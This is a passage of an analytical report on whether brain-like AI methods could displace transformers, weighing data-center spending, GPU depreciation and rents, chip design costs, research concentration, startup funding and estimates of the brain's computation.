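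Who owns Hugging Face probably matters less for brain-like methods than for rival chip makers. Google had nearly 100 outside customers for its TPUs by November, and Microsoft and Amazon have their own chips, but all these companies are competing to run the same kinds of model. Their competition may make dense matrix multiplication cheaper without making anything else faster. Google's TPUs do have separate SparseCores for scattered memory access, which Basile and colleagues say handle jobs such as looking up entries in large tables. A sparse brain-like method might be able to use them if somebody wrote the kernels.

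## What money already spent on data centers does to a change of method

The kernel in the invented port above cost $20,000 to write, while the data centers where such kernels run cost billions. The money already spent on them is a much smaller obstacle to a method that runs well on the same GPUs than to one that needs its own chips. The common argument that companies with billions in GPUs won't switch to a method that doesn't need them is therefore partly right.

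### How much money it is

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on servers, buildings and other long-lived equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That is 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole of 2026 also grew during the year:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
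| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Singh's *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms* cites Nikkei's count of their physical assets, which totaled $1.46 trillion at the end of June 2026. If the trillion-dollar forecast holds, they will spend about another $1.46 trillion between then and the end of 2027, so most of the chips they use at that point will have been installed after mid-2026.

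They have already promised much of the future money. The latest filings from the four companies and Oracle list about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, according to Bloomberg figures in Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*. Not all of this is for AI. Alphabet's $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for example, cover video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centers and power equipment.

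Debt pays for a growing part of this spending. The same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

### How long the chips last

Depreciation spreads the price of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it. A $40,000 chip with a four-year life adds $10,000 a year to a company's reported expenses, and assuming a longer life lowers that yearly expense and raises reported profit. Alphabet assumes a six-year life for its servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure. The other 35% goes to data centers, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years.

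Investors disagree about whether six years is realistic. Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market, estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). The chips themselves last longer than six years. Google's cloud service retired its last P100s in September, nine years after the chip came out, and Microsoft's dropped the V100 after eight (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). A research cluster with about 1,000 newer GPUs had to replace only six of them.

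Old chips have even become more expensive to rent. H100 rents rose 35% in the first part of 2026, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Rents could fall quickly if supply catches up with demand.

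### What a company should ignore

A sunk cost is money that nobody can get back. If a company paid $44,000 for a GPU last year, that money is gone whether the company runs a transformer on the GPU, runs something else on it or leaves it switched off, so it should not affect the choice. A payment due in 2030 should not affect the choice either if the contract can't be cancelled.

The choice should depend on the costs the company can still change. For an old chip, these are the running cost, mainly power and upkeep, and the rent the company gives up by using the chip itself. When rents are high, the second is much larger. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) describes an October interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made both points. He said Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after writing them off,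 and that he expected plenty of others to want them if it ever had too many.

A company that rents its computing, unlike one that owns its chips, never gets to pay only running costs. Feeley points out that its bill doesn't shrink once the chip has paid for itself.

### Three cases

The cases below use made-up round prices, except for the rent:

- A GPU costs $44,000, including its share of the server and the building. Over five years of constant use, that is $1 an hour, ignoring interest.
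- Running it costs $0.30 an hour.
- Renting it out brings in $2.74 an hour.
- A transformer needs 1,000 GPU hours to do a certain job, such as answering a large batch of questions.

On chips the company already owns, the job costs $300 to run.

**The new method runs well on existing GPUs.** Suppose it needs half as many operations and reaches the same utilization, so the job takes 500 hours and costs $150. If the company has 100,000 GPUs doing such jobs and the switch costs $100 million in engineering and training, the lower running cost pays for the switch in about nine months. If customers are waiting for computing, the company can rent out the 500 hours saved on each job for $1,370, which pays for the switch in a month.

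The data centers speed up the change here because the new method can use them from the first day. Companies also have a strong incentive to look for such methods. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

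**The new method runs poorly on existing GPUs.** The example method in the first section needs a tenth as many operations as a transformer, but it reaches only 1% of peak speed, compared with 80% for the transformer. The job therefore takes eight times as long, 8,000 hours instead of 1,000, and the running cost is $2,400 instead of $300.

Having already paid for its GPUs doesn't change how a company's costs compare between two methods that use the same chip, because the price of an hour cancels out. The new method is eight times as expensive whether an hour costs $0.30 or $2.74. A better kernel would make the two methods cost the same if it raised the new method's utilization from 1% to 8%.

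**If the new method needs new chips**, somebody has to design them first. In 2020, Hooker put the cost of a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years. Costs have risen a lot with newer manufacturing processes. A widely cited estimate from the consultancy International Business Strategies is about $540 million for a chip on a 5-nanometer process, most of it for software, verification and engineering before any chip goes on sale.

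Suppose that the design costs $500 million and that, apart from this, the new chip costs as much to make and run as a GPU. If its maker sells 100,000 of them, the design adds $5,000 to each chip, or $0.11 an hour, and the full cost is $1.41 an hour. If it sells only 10,000, the design adds $50,000 each, and the full cost is $2.44. The table shows how many times as fast as a GPU the new chip must do the job to match the old method's cost:

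| The alternative to the new chip | Cost per GPU hour | With 100,000 chips sold | With 10,000 chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old GPU with no other use | $0.30 | 4.7 times | 8.1 times |
| A new GPU | $1.30 | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |
| An old GPU the owner could rent out | $2.74 | 0.5 times | 0.9 times |

The first row gives the usual argument for lock-in by capital. The old chips only have to cover their running costs, while the new ones also have to cover their purchase price and design costs.

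The last row looks very easy to meet, even with a slower chip, because a shortage has made rents high. The same shortage would probably raise the price of making the new chip too. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said in November that all the NVIDIA computing capacity at cloud companies was in full use, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

The row that applies can also change as the new method spreads. The first jobs to move free up GPUs that other customers want, so the new chip has to beat the rental price. As more jobs move, there are more spare GPUs and fewer customers for them, so the rent falls toward the running cost and each further job is harder to win. A new chip could therefore take a good share of the market early on and then stall, while the old GPUs stay in use until they break or their power costs too much.

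Half a billion dollars is less than 0.1% of what the four companies plan to spend this year, so they could afford to design a chip for a brain-like method many times over. That cost is a serious obstacle for a small laboratory, or for anyone who doubts that enough people will buy the chip. The wait may be worse than the cost, because a designer who starts today has to beat the GPUs of 2029. Memory speed, which limits many brain-like methods, rose almost sixfold from NVIDIA's H100 to its Rubin, which began shipping four years later.

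### Why the money still affects the decision

Companies don't always ignore sunk costs, and some of the reasons are quite sensible.

Contracts can make it expensive for a company to leave a data center it no longer needs. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana belongs mostly to funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, which raised about $27 billion in bonds to build it. Meta will rent it from 2029, for four years at first, and can stay for 20. If Meta leaves early, it has to compensate the bondholders for losses, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026). Meta considers such a payment unlikely and doesn't count it as a debt. Murugaboopathy, a Reuters journalist who added up such leases in August, calls the capacity "difficult to shed" if demand for AI falls short.

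Meta's building leases don't require it to run transformers, so the contracts are a bigger obstacle to a method that needs far less computing than to one that needs a different kind of computing.

Borrowing may also make it harder to change methods. According to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), chip suppliers and data center developers borrow against the big companies' leases, guarantees and purchase commitments. A company that wanted to cancel a GPU order because a better method had come along might have to deal with a supplier whose loans depended on that order. Meta has also announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Chip makers presumably give such support to customers who will buy their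 chips. It is unknown how much any of this has influenced technical decisions.

A change of method can also force managers to report a loss to shareholders. A company that bought 100,000 of the $44,000 GPUs three years ago would still have them in its accounts at $2 billion if it had assumed a life of 5.5 years, as Meta does for most of its servers, or at $1.1 billion if it had assumed four years. Under US rules, a company has to write equipment down once the cash it expects from using and selling it falls below the value in its accounts. A manager who adopts a method that makes the GPUs useless therefore has to announce and explain a loss of up to $2 billion, even though no cash leaves the company. Assuming a longer life for the GPUs increases profit now but makes the eventual loss larger.

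Pressure from shareholders also favors a change of method. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after they have paid for investments, fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion. Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13% the day after its October results. Managers under this pressure would welcome a method that did the same work with fewer chips, as long as it ran on the chips they already have.

The last reason is the profit a company still expects to make from its current method. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the monopolist's new product replaces its old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from transformers, and a brain-like method would earn $12 billion a year for whoever sells it. A newcomer would gain the full $12 billion, but the incumbent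 would gain only $2 billion. If developing the method costs the equivalent of $5 billion a year, only the newcomer would profit from developing it.

This holds only if the incumbent's $10 billion is safe. If a rival would otherwise develop the method and take the market, the incumbent is choosing between $12 billion and almost nothing, and it has as much reason to invest as the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this objection in 1982. The leading AI companies compete so closely that none can count on keeping its customers, so the replacement effect is probably weak among them. NVIDIA is closer to Arrow's monopolist because a method that didn't need GPUs would destroy much of its business. That may be why the brain-like feature it has invested in, the recurrent layers in its Nemotron models, runs on GPUs.

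### Scott Alexander's argument

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that all this matters less than people think. He grants, for the sake of argument, that language models can never become a general AI, but he disagrees with those who conclude that general AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm.

He starts with timing. Transformers are nine years old, and modern deep learning is about 16. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will last about as long again. So he expects the next advance as large as transformers in nine years, and the next one as large as deep learning in 16, but with a 25% chance that they come within three and five years. His numbers fit a simple formula:

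chance within x years = x / (x + years since the last one)

For transformers and three years, that is 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%.

This is a very rough way to forecast, because it rests on one gap for each kind of advance and Alexander picked the landmarks himself. He answers the objection that the easy discoveries are gone by saying that the growing number of researchers usually makes up for it. That answer is weaker if most of the new researchers work on language models.

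It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up. Companies have already done that, so a laboratory willing to try a new paradigm could quickly give it enough computing to train a model the size of a human brain. He thinks laboratories won't do this while more computing still improves language models, because new paradigms aren't necessary and "frontier labs won't risk pursuing them". If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try out proposals they already have, and then for progress to resume.

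The prices above support the part about risk. Training a new kind of model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days takes 21.6 million GPU hours. A company that owns the chips would spend about $6.5 million to run them and, at October's rent, give up $59 million in rent from customers. So experiments are expensive during a boom even for a company that owns its chips. If language models stopped improving and demand fell, rents would fall too, and the same experiment might cost little more than the electricity.

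Recurrent layers are evidence that a new method can spread quickly when it runs on existing hardware. They went from Mamba to NVIDIA's largest Nemotron model in less than three years, and most of the computing hardware they needed was already installed.

But Mamba was designed to run well on GPUs. Alexander's argument works only if the new method also runs well on them, which he doesn't discuss. By the first section's estimate, a network in which every copy learns its own weights would reach about a third of 1% of an H100's peak speed, while a transformer can reach 80%. A data center with 100,000 H100s would then do about as much arithmetic for such a network as 420 H100s do for a transformer. That could be enough if the method needed much less arithmetic. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to wait for new chips, and the few months of confusion would become several years.

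The available proposals also have to be good enough for a laboratory to see their promise. Predictive coding took years to get from small photographs to Tiny ImageNet, and a laboratory in a hurry might drop a method at that stage after a week. How far the alternatives have developed by the time a laboratory tries them depends partly on who funds them until then.

### Chips that can only run transformers

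The opposite worry is that the next round of spending will go to chips that can't run new methods. In 2024, the startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer's structure built into its circuits. The company claimed that eight of them could replace 160 H100s for running a large language model, but acknowledged that they couldn't run convolutional or recurrent networks.

A transformer-only chip has value only while people use transformers. Rajgopal notes that specialized equipment can sell for far less than it is worth to its owner, because nobody else needs it. But the buyer's risk may be smaller than it looks. If the chip did five times as much work as a GPU of the same price, it would do in one year what the GPU does in five, and its owner could then throw it away and be no worse off than if they had bought the GPU.

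So chips of this kind probably wouldn't lock in their owners, but they would hurt a brain-like method by cutting the price of running transformers to a fifth. Hooker described this mechanism for accelerators in general, and these chips would take it one step further. If they were made on a large scale, they would also take factory capacity and engineers away from more flexible chips.

So far, the big companies have mostly bought NVIDIA's GPUs or built their own accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, and both can run other kinds of programs. For example, an ordinary RTX 4090 ran the cortex simulation described earlier. But dense methods still run much faster on these chips, and neither the contracts nor the borrowing changes that.

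Buildings, power connections and cooling are easier to reuse than servers. If a brain-like method needed entirely new chips, Alphabet would have to replace its servers, which it expects to do within about six years anyway. Most of its spending on the data centers themselves would probably still be useful, although new chips sometimes need different power supplies or cooling.

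## Measuring how concentrated research and talent have become

How much a laboratory could draw on existing work on brain-like methods depends on how many people have been doing that work. Critics sometimes call AI research a monoculture, which can reasonably be defined as a field that puts so much of its talent and money into one method that nobody would find out if another were better. No single measure covers all of this, so researchers have measured parts of it, such as the topics of papers and the jobs that new PhDs take.

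### Scoring the diversity of topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, scored the diversity of AI papers in three ways:

- **Balance** squares each topic's share of the papers and adds up the squares. A field with one topic scores 1, and a field with ten equal topics scores 0.1.
- **Weitzman's measure** adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each has.
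- **The Rao-Stirling index** multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results.

The distance between two topics depends on how often they occur in the same papers. Suppose it is 0.2 between language models and image generators, and 0.9 between spiking networks and either of the others. Here are two invented fields:

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
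| Language models | 60% | 60% |
| Image generators | 30% | 10% |
| Spiking networks | 10% | 30% |
| Balance (higher means more concentrated) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rao-Stirling (higher means more diverse) | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The two fields have the same balance, and they also score the same on Weitzman's measure because they contain the same topics. Field B is more diverse by the Rao-Stirling index because its second-largest topic has little in common with its largest. This index is probably the most useful of these scores for questions about hardware, since language models and image generators both rely on dense matrix multiplication.

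### AI papers up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. They identified the AI papers by their vocabulary. They then used a program to group words that tend to occur together into 750 topics, and kept 557 of them.

AI papers made up 20% of everything on the site in the first half of 2020. Their diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017 by the balance and Rao-Stirling scores, while Weitzman's measure mostly leveled off earlier. The general pattern held when the team changed the definition of an AI paper, switched to another topic program, or used the same number of papers from each year. The main finding is that diversity stopped growing, which is a weaker claim than the "narrowing" in the title.

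Papers with a company co-author were less diverse than other papers on every measure. The evidence about individual institutions is weaker. The team compared 188 organizations, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies scored as less diverse in 15 of the 18 versions of this analysis, but by the published t-values, only five of those differences are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some universities were also among the least diverse institutions. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were in the same group as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error are wide.

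Company papers also received about twice as many citations, 26.5 on average against 13.6, and kept a lead of about that size when the team adjusted for topic and year. Klinger and colleagues suspect that companies steer the field this way but acknowledge that their data can't show it.

The study provides little evidence about brain-like methods. One of the site's categories, Neural and Evolutionary Computing, lost ground in the 2010s, and companies wrote relatively little in it. But the category also includes work that has little to do with neurons, such as swarm optimization. And companies were overrepresented in one of its more brain-like topics, recurrent networks.

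The data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so the stagnation began before language models became dominant. Language models have surely gained a much larger share of papers since then, but a simple keyword count would measure that share poorly. It would include a hospital study that uses a chatbot to summarize notes as language-model research, and it would count SpikingBrain as both language-model and brain-like research. A better count would include only papers that propose or test a learning method.

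Even when measured accurately, a topic's share of papers can mislead in a field that grows this fast. A topic that falls from 5% of 1,000 papers to 1% of 20,000 has grown from 50 papers to 200. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures like theirs may underestimate the range of ideas that people are exploring.

### Industry's share of people and computing

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 article in the journal Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They measured how far AI research had moved from universities to companies:

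| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Companies' share of the ten largest models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| How often companies, alone or with universities, had the best model on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

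Computing is the measure most relevant to lock-in. In image classification, company models were on average 29 times as big as academic ones in 2021. Academic demand for GPUs on Canada's public research computers had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the supply had met only 20% of it. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that companies were responsible for almost all of the training runs that use the most computing.

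Ahmed and his co-authors note that the figure for PhDs was still below the average for engineering, though they expected it to pass that average soon.

Industry's share is also a poor measure of any one method's share. Much of the work on sparse and recurrent networks described earlier came from companies, including Apple, Meta and NVIDIA. A company researcher can often test an unusual idea at a size that no university can afford, but the company decides which ideas to test at that size.

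### Why researchers stay with the main method

Klinger and colleagues describe a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu that offers an explanation for why researchers crowd into a leading technology. In the model, researchers can either improve the leading technology or work on an alternative. They have strong incentives to improve the leader, even when society would be better off with more variety, because nobody who works on an alternative captures its full benefit. Suppose a student's work on spiking networks raises the chance of a $10 billion breakthrough by one in 10,000. That work is worth an expected $1 million to society, but if the breakthrough comes ten years later, somebody else will probably collect the money.

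Computing is the mechanism with the most direct evidence. Ahmed said many of the researchers his team spoke to had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete with companies, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics are getting "priced out".

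Benchmarks add to the problem because leaderboards usually rank models by score, regardless of size. If the leader is 29 times as big, a university's new method will probably lose, even if it would win at equal size. A reviewer who insists on that comparison in effect requires a large computing budget. Klinger and colleagues suggest new benchmarks that capture the strengths of other designs, and NeuroBench is an attempt at this for neuromorphic methods. It is harder to say how often reviewers reject papers for this reason.

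Jobs and pay probably push students the same way. If about 70% of new PhDs join companies, students have good reason to consider what companies work on, which in Klinger and colleagues' data included recommendation systems, advertising and getting programs to run faster on GPUs. A thesis on local learning rules teaches many transferable skills, but an employer who needs someone to train language models right away would rather hire someone who has already done it.

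### Testimony from people who left

Several prominent researchers have said that large laboratories leave little room for other approaches. These are personal accounts, and most of these researchers now run or work for companies that benefit if people believe the claim.

Jerry Tworek is the most interesting case because he had been so successful with the main method. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), he led the work on o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. He left in January 2026 after about seven years, writing in his farewell letter that he wanted to explore kinds of research that are hard to do at OpenAI. The newspaper also cites a Wired report that he had struggled to get resources for his next projects and had disagreed with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

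Tworek then founded Core Automation to develop new learning algorithms. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports his view that deep learning research "is done". The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports a milder view, that current designs can still improve but have limits.

Yann LeCun, whose zip-code network was an early success for deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end. Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer and a founder of Sakana AI, said in 2025 that he was sick of transformers and blamed competition and investor pressure for narrowing research. According to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Louis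 Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end.

These accounts are decent evidence that at least one leading laboratory turned down research a senior employee thought important, but much weaker evidence that the laboratory was wrong. They also come from a skewed sample, because researchers who are happy working on language models have no reason to give interviews about leaving. The departures count somewhat against lock-in, because the people who left could often raise money to do the work elsewhere.

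### Money for other approaches

Investors have put large sums into alternatives to language models, but only a small part of the money has gone to brain-like methods.

Flourish is the clearest brain-like case. It raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). That figure comes from a Wired report in June, five weeks after Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) described talks at the same valuation. One founder, the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, led the work on Meta's Neural Band, a wristband that reads hand gestures. The company is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that many researchers think play a key role in how the cortex processes information. It reportedly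 expects a breakthrough within five years.

Flourish wants its system to run on 20 to 50 watts but had not shown a working version by June, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). The company estimates that a server GPU uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain. If the brain runs on 20 watts, the GPU uses about 600 watts, or 12 to 30 times the target. A 20-watt machine would be no more efficient than that GPU if it did only a thirtieth of the work.

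In the nearer term, Flourish wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and it is in talks with an unnamed chip maker about a processor to run it. Running the model on these devices would avoid much of the problem with continual learning on GPUs, because a transformer with only one user can't batch many people's requests either.

Pathway, the company that developed the Dragon Hatchling language model, also takes ideas from the brain. Unlike Flourish, it has published a working model, though a small one.

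Two of the new laboratories have brain-like goals but are not committed to a brain-like method. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index to build systems that learn from far less data. It estimates that people are 100,000 to 1 million times as data-efficient as current models, and it may replace gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. Core Automation wants models that learn continually and need a hundredth of the data. In January it was seeking $500 million to $1 billion, which doesn't count as money raised.

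The largest sums have gone to world models, which learn to predict what happens in a physical environment. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the funding of AMI Labs, LeCun's company, at $1.03 billion. Co-founder Michael Rabbat has said the company is still doing research and has given no timetable for a product, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. LeCun's preferred design, called JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the next word or pixel. That differs substantially from language models, but the versions Meta published while LeCun was there are transformers trained with backpropagation, so they run as well on GPUs as language models do.

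World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, turns pictures and video into interactive 3D scenes. In September 2026, the chip maker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in stock, according to InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026). AMD expects Li's team to help it design hardware and software for new kinds of models. Hooker would probably see some hope in this, since machine-learning researchers rarely have so much influence on chips. But the chips would suit world models, so a brain-like method would benefit only by accident.

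The company Accelerated Understanding has moved further from the transformer. Its physics model uses neural operators, networks that learn how physical quantities change over space and time, according to NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model*. The model has no obvious connection to the brain either.

Jeff Bezos's investments illustrate how investors weigh these options. He supplied roughly $100 million, about a fifth of Flourish's funding round. In the same month, Prometheus, a company he co-founded to apply AI to the physical world, raised $12 billion, 24 times the size of Flourish's round.

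### Comparing the sums with spending on scaling

Flourish, AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes have together raised about $1.7 billion, less than the four largest data-center builders plan to spend per day this year. This comparison exaggerates the startups' disadvantage, because most of the data centers serve customers, while the startups' money is for research.

If the startup Flourish spent its entire $500 million on renting H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour, it would get about 180 million GPU hours. That is enough to run 20,800 GPUs for a year, or to do eight 90-day training runs on 10,000 GPUs each. No university could afford that much computing. Flourish also has to pay for microscopes and salaries, so it could do fewer runs in practice.

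A method that fits the hardware poorly gets less computation for the same money. At the 1% utilization in the earlier examples, those 20,800 GPUs do only as much arithmetic as 260 GPUs running a transformer. A well-funded startup with such a method can therefore still be short of computing power, which is presumably one reason Flourish is talking to a chip maker.

### How many attempts a field needs

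A healthy field needs enough attempts that somebody notices a better method if there is one. It doesn't need to fund every method equally. If ten methods each received a tenth of the money, nine of those shares would probably be wasted, and progress on the best method would slow down.

Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 41% with five attempts, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Most of the benefit comes from the early attempts, so a few well-funded laboratories could be nearly as good as a large movement. This is true only if they try different things, because five companies that all copied cortical columns would be closer to one attempt than to five.

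Each attempt also has to be big enough. Klinger and colleagues suggest looking for the "minimum viable threshold", below which a topic can't sustain itself. That threshold seems low for early research on brain-like methods. Two people developed Mamba, and many of the predictive coding experiments ran on single GPUs. The threshold is much higher for the next stage, showing that a method keeps its advantage in a large model, and predictive coding is stuck roughly there now. Universities mostly can't pay for that work, and companies have little reason to until the method looks promising.

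Governments could fill this gap, but US agencies outside defense put only $1.5 billion into AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent over $340 billion. Klinger and colleagues also expect officials to favor whatever works today and to have trouble telling a neglected good idea from a bad one. Giving academics more computing power avoids some of these problems, since officials don't have to pick the method.

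The worry about a monoculture is therefore weak for alternatives to language models in general, which now have billions of dollars in funding, but stronger for brain-like methods. Flourish is the only company above with hundreds of millions of dollars and a clear plan to copy the brain, and that plan depends mainly on what it finds with its microscopes. If it spent five years studying cortical columns and found nothing useful, that would be very little evidence against predictive coding, equilibrium propagation or any other local learning rule.

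## How large an efficiency gain would outweigh a poor fit

A brain-like method that runs badly on GPUs can still win if it needs far less computation than a language model for the same result. The break-even gain is the factor by which it must cut the number of operations for its total cost to match the incumbent's:

break-even gain = utilization penalty × price ratio ÷ (1 − engineering share)

The utilization penalty is the old method's utilization divided by the new one's. The price ratio is the hourly cost of the new method's chips divided by that of the old method's chips. The engineering share is the cost of kernels, porting and retraining, divided by what the company would have spent on computing for the old method.

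If a transformer reaches 80% of a GPU's peak and a new method reaches 1%, the penalty is 80. The price ratio is 1 because both use the same chips. If engineering for the switch costs $20 million and the old computing bill would have been $100 million, the engineering share is 0.2, so the break-even gain is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. With a bill of $10 billion, the break-even gain stays close to 80. With a bill of $20 million or less, no gain is large enough, because the engineering costs at least as much as the company could save on computing.

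A special chip costs more per hour than a GPU but reduces the speed penalty for the new method. At the prices given earlier, an hour on a chip that sells 10,000 units costs 1.9 times as much as an hour on a new GPU. If the chip ran the new method half as fast as a GPU runs a transformer, the method would need an efficiency gain of only 3.8 times to break even.

On existing GPUs, the penalty is about 240-fold for a network in which every copy learns its own weights, and roughly 300- to 900-fold per active connection for irregular sparsity in large batches. An algorithm can outweigh this penalty by using fewer operations per training example or by learning from fewer examples. Predictive coding has almost no penalty, but it takes about seven times as many operations as backpropagation in a ten-layer network, so it would have to learn from a seventh of the examples just to match backpropagation.

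None of the methods described so far has shown an efficiency gain in the hundreds on a task that language models do well. The case for such a gain rests mostly on the brain. Steven Byrnes, who expects general AI to come from brain-like algorithms, makes the strongest version of this case, but he also thinks language models will never become general AI. If he is right, the formula doesn't apply to general AI, because there would be no existing system whose cost the new method had to match. The only question about cost would be whether anyone could afford the new method.

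### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation

Byrnes starts from the work of Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which asks how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can, given the right software. Joseph Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, and he consulted more than 30 experts. A summary he wrote for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the report, gives the main calculation:

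1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons (10¹⁴ is 100 trillion).
2. Each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross a synapse every second.
3. A computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each crossing.

The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Working out when each neuron fires takes another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks this second range plausibly covers learning too, though he is less sure of that. He thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹.

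An amount that is enough may be more than is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example nearby is made of steel. Calculating how many bricks could do the steel's job gives a sufficient number, but not necessarily the smallest one.

He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and memory bandwidth it needs, and warns that his figures don't show which actual computers could match a brain. This assumption leaves out most of the difficulty of running a method that fits GPUs badly.

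### Byrnes's adjustments

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes lowers most of Carlsmith's numbers:

| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 to 1 | closer to 0.1 |
| Crossings per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Operations per crossing | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | at most 10¹⁴ |

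He traces the higher synapse count to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that treated all neurons like the large, heavily connected ones in the cortex. He prefers the lower firing rate because the neurons that fire fastest have few of the brain's synapses. For the third change, he cites a model in which a neuron's branches do little more than check whether certain inputs arrive together, which might take less than one operation each time a signal crosses a synapse.

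He then argues that a sensible program could do the same job with perhaps 100 times fewer operations, because it wouldn't have to imitate neurons. He says he is stating this factor without justification, and he doesn't use it to lower his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second, which he calls a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090 can do about that many on its ordinary cores (8.3 × 10¹³).

His argument about memory is more surprising. He estimates that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse:

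1. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which probably compress to about 100 gigabytes.
2. GPT-3 probably knows about 100 times as much as any one person about things like grammar, celebrities and insects, so a person's share is about 1 gigabyte.
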